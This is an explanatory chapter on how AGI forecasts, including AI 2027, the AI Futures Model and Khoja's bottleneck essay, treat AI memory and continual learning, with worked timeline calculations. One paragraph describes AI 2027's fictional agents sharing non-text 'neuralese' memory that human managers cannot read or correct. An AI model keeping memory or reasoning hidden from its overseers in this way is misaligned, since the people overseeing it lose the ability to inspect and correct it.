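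## What published forecasts of general intelligence assume about memory

Most of the people quoted in the previous section gave a date without showing how they reached it. Some published forecasts include the calculation, so readers can check whether the date depends on memory.

### Two memory steps in AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and the rest of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems overtake people at every task during 2027.

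OpenBrain improves its systems' memory twice. In January 2027, its model Agent-2 never really finishes training, because the company updates the weights every day with data that the previous day's version generated. This is continual learning, but Agent-2 learns mostly from video games, programming problems and research tasks that OpenBrain sets, rather than on the job, as Patel has in mind.

In March 2027, Agent-3 gets a memory that doesn't consist of words. A model that reasons in text can pass only one token at a time back to its earlier layers. If it has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each one carries

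$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6 \text{ bits}$$

A model's internal state at each step is a list of several thousand numbers. Passing that list directly to the next step could transmit over 1,000 times as much information as passing a token of text, and AI 2027 calls this "neuralese". The scenario's Agent-3 stores its long-term memories in a similar form. Some of its memory banks last for one task, and others serve all the agents working for one person, company or type of job. A finance department's agents could then share a memory, but their manager would be unable to read it or delete a bad entry.

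Kokotajlo and his co-authors believed that no leading company had used this in its best models yet, probably because it makes training less efficient. They expected research to reduce that inefficiency by April 2027. They also thought another technique might have the same effect, or that the first systems to automate AI research might still think mostly in plain English.

The scenario's date for a superhuman coder, early 2027, rests on a calculation that doesn't include either step. The authors took METR's time horizons, started at 30 minutes with a doubling time of four months, and assumed that each doubling would be 15% easier than the one before. They thought a superhuman coder would need to succeed on 80% of tasks that take a person about a year. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that requires 12 doublings, and if "15% easier" means 15% less time, they take

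$$4\times\frac{1-0.85^{12}}{1-0.85}\approx 23 \text{ months}$$

AI 2027 starts its forecast in early 2025 and arrives at early 2027 by assuming that the doubling time shrinks. With a constant doubling time, the same progress would take 48 months, until early 2029. Agent-3's memory helps explain how progress might continue, but the scenario could have used a different invention and kept the same date.

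2027 was early even for Kokotajlo and his co-authors. Their median forecasts for a superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030, although some of them considered 2027 the single most likely year. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also points out that adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true as written.

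### How the authors graded it

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A later update from the project put it at 70% to 90%.

The graded prediction most relevant to memory is that by late 2025 it would be a misnomer to say a model "finishes training", because developers would keep updating and partly retraining it. The authors counted this as correct because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of the same base model. One reader, who had taken it to mean daily or weekly training on the latest news, gave it a B or B minus. As the authors read it, the prediction is about how often a company retrains its models, and it could come true without any agent learning from its own work.

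The later grading doesn't mention memory, presumably because the scenario places both main advances in memory in 2027. By the authors' simple conversion, an event due 21 months after publication takes 28 months at 75% of the scenario's pace. Daily updates to the weights would then arrive around August 2027 and the wordless memory towards the end of that year. But the 75% comes from quantities such as revenue, computing power and benchmark scores, which tend to grow fairly steadily, so it is a poor guide to when researchers will make a particular invention work.

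### Extending a trend

The group's later forecasts rely on a mathematical model instead of a story. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when an "automated coder" will be able to replace a company's entire programming staff. It extends METR's trend to the time horizon the forecasters think such a coder would need, then adjusts for other influences. Slower growth in computing power and other inputs could slow the trend. AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it, as could a tendency for each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last.

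The published overview mentions continual learning among the questions that forecasters have to settle by intuition, but it doesn't list memory, or any other specific missing ability, as a separate influence. Kokotajlo singles out continual learning and data efficiency (how much a system learns from each example) as especially plausible limits on AI. He is generally unimpressed by claims that AI has hit a limit, though, because researchers have overcome so many supposed limits in the past decade.

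Someone who expects missing memory to slow progress can still include that in the model indirectly, by making each doubling of the time horizon harder than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this one parameter, out of 33, can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. It argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the right value.

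Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project has since added two other ways to set the date. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the forecasters prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If $u_0$ is today's uplift, $u_{AC}$ is the uplift at which an automated coder exists, and $u-1$ doubles every $D$ months, the wait is

$$T=D\log_2\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}$$

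Kokotajlo's estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20, which give 21 months.

This formula shows how a missing ability could slow progress. Suppose memory doesn't matter much until programmers are working five times as fast, which takes 10 months. By then, agents can write almost any code but don't know what the team decided last month. If the doubling time then rises from five months to ten, the rest takes about 22 months instead of 11, and the automated coder arrives 11 months late. If uplift stops rising at five, the automated coder never arrives.

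METR's self-contained tasks might not reveal such a slowdown. Uplift and revenue should reflect it better, since programmers and customers use agents for real work. Brendan Halstead, who contributed to the update, writes that the uplift trend already includes the effect so far of another obstacle, "epistemics and alignment", but could slow if agents improve less quickly in these than in technical skill. Memory limits are likewise already part of the trend, and could slow it if memory lags behind technical skill.

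So far, revenue shows no sign of a slowdown. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion projected in *AI 2027*. This is mild evidence against the view that a lack of memory severely limits how useful AI can be, although customers may be paying mostly for work that needs little memory.

Kokotajlo is encouraged that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all give similar dates. That agreement is less reassuring about memory, because all three methods extrapolate from past trends and would be wrong if memory became a serious obstacle only later.

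The group's revisions to its forecasts have also had little to do with memory. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited new models and a faster METR trend. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

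These dates are for programming, where persistent memory seems to matter least. The forecasters' broader milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which would presumably have to learn a job as well as an expert does. But the group calls its conversion from research ability to general ability very rough. In February 2026, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence about a year after full coding automation, and Lifland expected it about two years after. On that schedule, automated researchers would have to solve continual learning within a year or two, if people hadn't already solved it. Patel's November forecast relies on much the same assumption. The latest forecasts also assume that progress is as fast as technically feasible, so they leave out regulatory delays.

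### One breakthrough and a lot of engineering

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the ten-part definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, has made a forecast that depends on memory. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the remaining gaps by the kind of progress needed to close them: ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" comparable to OpenAI's first reasoning model, or a paradigm shift on the scale of the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

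The forecasters think ordinary engineering can probably close every gap except long-term memory storage, which they think needs a standard breakthrough. They don't date any individual gap, but their examples show why they treat memory differently. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%. People average 88.9%, which models would reach in another ten months if they kept improving at the same rate. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so there is no trend to extend.

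Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The other nine abilities can contribute at most 90 points, so such a model would need more than 5 of the 10 points for memory storage. His forecast therefore implies at least the same chances of reaching that memory score by those dates. The implied chances are higher if he doubts that engineers will close the gaps in the other abilities. If he were 90% sure that they would do so by the end of 2028, independently of memory, his forecast would imply a 56% chance for memory by then.

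That is fairly confident for the gap that Khoja and Hiscott call the most uncertain. As evidence that a standard breakthrough will be enough, they cite the substantial resources AI companies are now putting into the problem and Amodei's view that the solution may be close to existing ideas. Neither shows how hard the problem is. In a later note on the essay, Khoja writes that newer models have made him more confident in his dates. Better vision or reasoning would be a good reason to expect the other gaps to close, but progress by frozen models is weak evidence about a breakthrough in memory.

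### Expert surveys and forecasting sites

The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The answers also depended heavily on whether respondents estimated the probability of reaching a milestone by a given year or the year by which that probability would reach a given level.

Users of Metaculus and Manifold, two public forecasting sites, expected AGI much sooner. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2030, according to the same group's December 2025 overview.

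These dates don't show how much of the wait forecasters attribute to memory. A stricter definition of AGI may make memory more important, since an AI that forgot each day's work would have trouble matching a professional with years in the job, but we can't tell from a median date whether forecasters considered this.

Forecasters can also agree about future test scores and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that some people have longer timelines because they doubt that benchmarks track progress towards AGI, not because they expect scores to rise slowly. Someone who thinks continual learning is the main obstacle could hold this view, and an excellent score on a benchmark of self-contained tasks would then give them little reason to change their forecast.

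*hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecasts learning from practice more directly, giving a 20% chance that an AI will win the card game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player with 50 hours' experience of it. The AI gets a similar amount of time to practise. Its training must not include guides to the game, and its developers must not tune it or its harness to play. This is one writer's estimate about one game, but the challenge would test whether an agent can keep improving at something unfamiliar over many hours.

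### A sudden jump or steady progress?

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that one invention could suddenly make existing models far more useful, in which case forecasts that extend trends could all be too late. An overhang is ability that has built up but can't be fully used until a missing part arrives. According to the essay, models already have superhuman knowledge in their weights and can hold a whole book in their context window, but nothing connects the two. If researchers find a way to connect them, and no other major obstacle appears, AGI could come sooner than expected. *Transformer* suggests that a widely deployed model with continual learning could greatly speed up changes in the labour market.

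The essay compares this to reinforcement learning, which many people credit for the faster growth in METR's time horizons since 2024. But that comparison supports a more modest conclusion, that the trend would get much steeper without a single moment at which everything changes. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four and a half, time horizons grow about 40-fold in two years instead of 11-fold.

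The essay also argues that continual learning might spread slowly because updating separate weights for every user is expensive. It therefore predicts that the earliest uses will be those where many people can share one set of updates. It describes large companies as the most interesting possibility, because they might pay for a model trained on their own documents and code. Ordinary chatbots would change little.

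Training data may be another constraint. One reader of *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* comments that developers teach models to handle long texts by training them on books, PDFs and unrelated snippets joined together. Such texts rarely show somebody failing, getting feedback and doing better next time. The reader suggests that Titans might already be capable of crude continual learning if someone trained it on the right examples. A company that already had such examples might make rapid progress, while one that had to collect them from agents at work would need months or years.

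Patel expects continual learning to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. He also points out that AI companies pay for training environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which he thinks would be pointless if models were about to start learning such things on the job. This spending is weak evidence, though, because a company that expected continual learning in two years would still want something to sell in the meantime.

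A pair of invented scenarios shows what is at stake. Let $S$ be the share of office tasks that an agent could do if it had all the information it needed. Suppose half of all tasks depend on experience from earlier sessions, and let $m$ be the fraction of that experience the agent can actually use. It then completes

$$S\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}m\right)$$

of all tasks. In both scenarios, $S$ rises from 50% at the end of 2026 to 90% at the end of 2030, and $m$ starts at 0.2. In the sudden scenario, $m$ stays at 0.2 until a breakthrough during 2028 raises it to 0.9. In the gradual one, it increases by 0.15 every year.

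| End of year | With all the information ($S$) | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2027 | 65% | 39% | 44% |
| 2028 | 75% | 71% | 56% |
| 2029 | 85% | 81% | 70% |
| 2030 | 90% | 86% | 81% |

The sudden scenario looks worse at the end of 2027, so a forecaster who extended the trend from there would badly underestimate 2028, when the share of completed tasks rises by 32 points, 26 of them from memory. The same breakthrough at the end of 2026 would have added only 17.5 points, because the underlying model was weaker. This illustrates the overhang argument that the longer memory lags behind other abilities, the bigger the jump when it catches up. But by 2030 the scenarios are only five points apart, and even perfect memory couldn't raise either above 90%.

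The evidence so far fits the gradual scenario better. Notes help agents with repetitive work, and newer models seem to use them more effectively, so part of any overhang is already in use. A sudden jump remains possible if Sutton is right that agents can't learn some skills from notes.

Yearly tests of the same agents with and without memory would help to distinguish the gradual scenario from the sudden one. In the gradual scenario, the advantage over an agent with no usable memory grows from 5 points at the end of 2026 to about 19 at the end of 2028. In the sudden scenario, the advantage is still only 6.5 points at the end of 2027, a few months before the jump.
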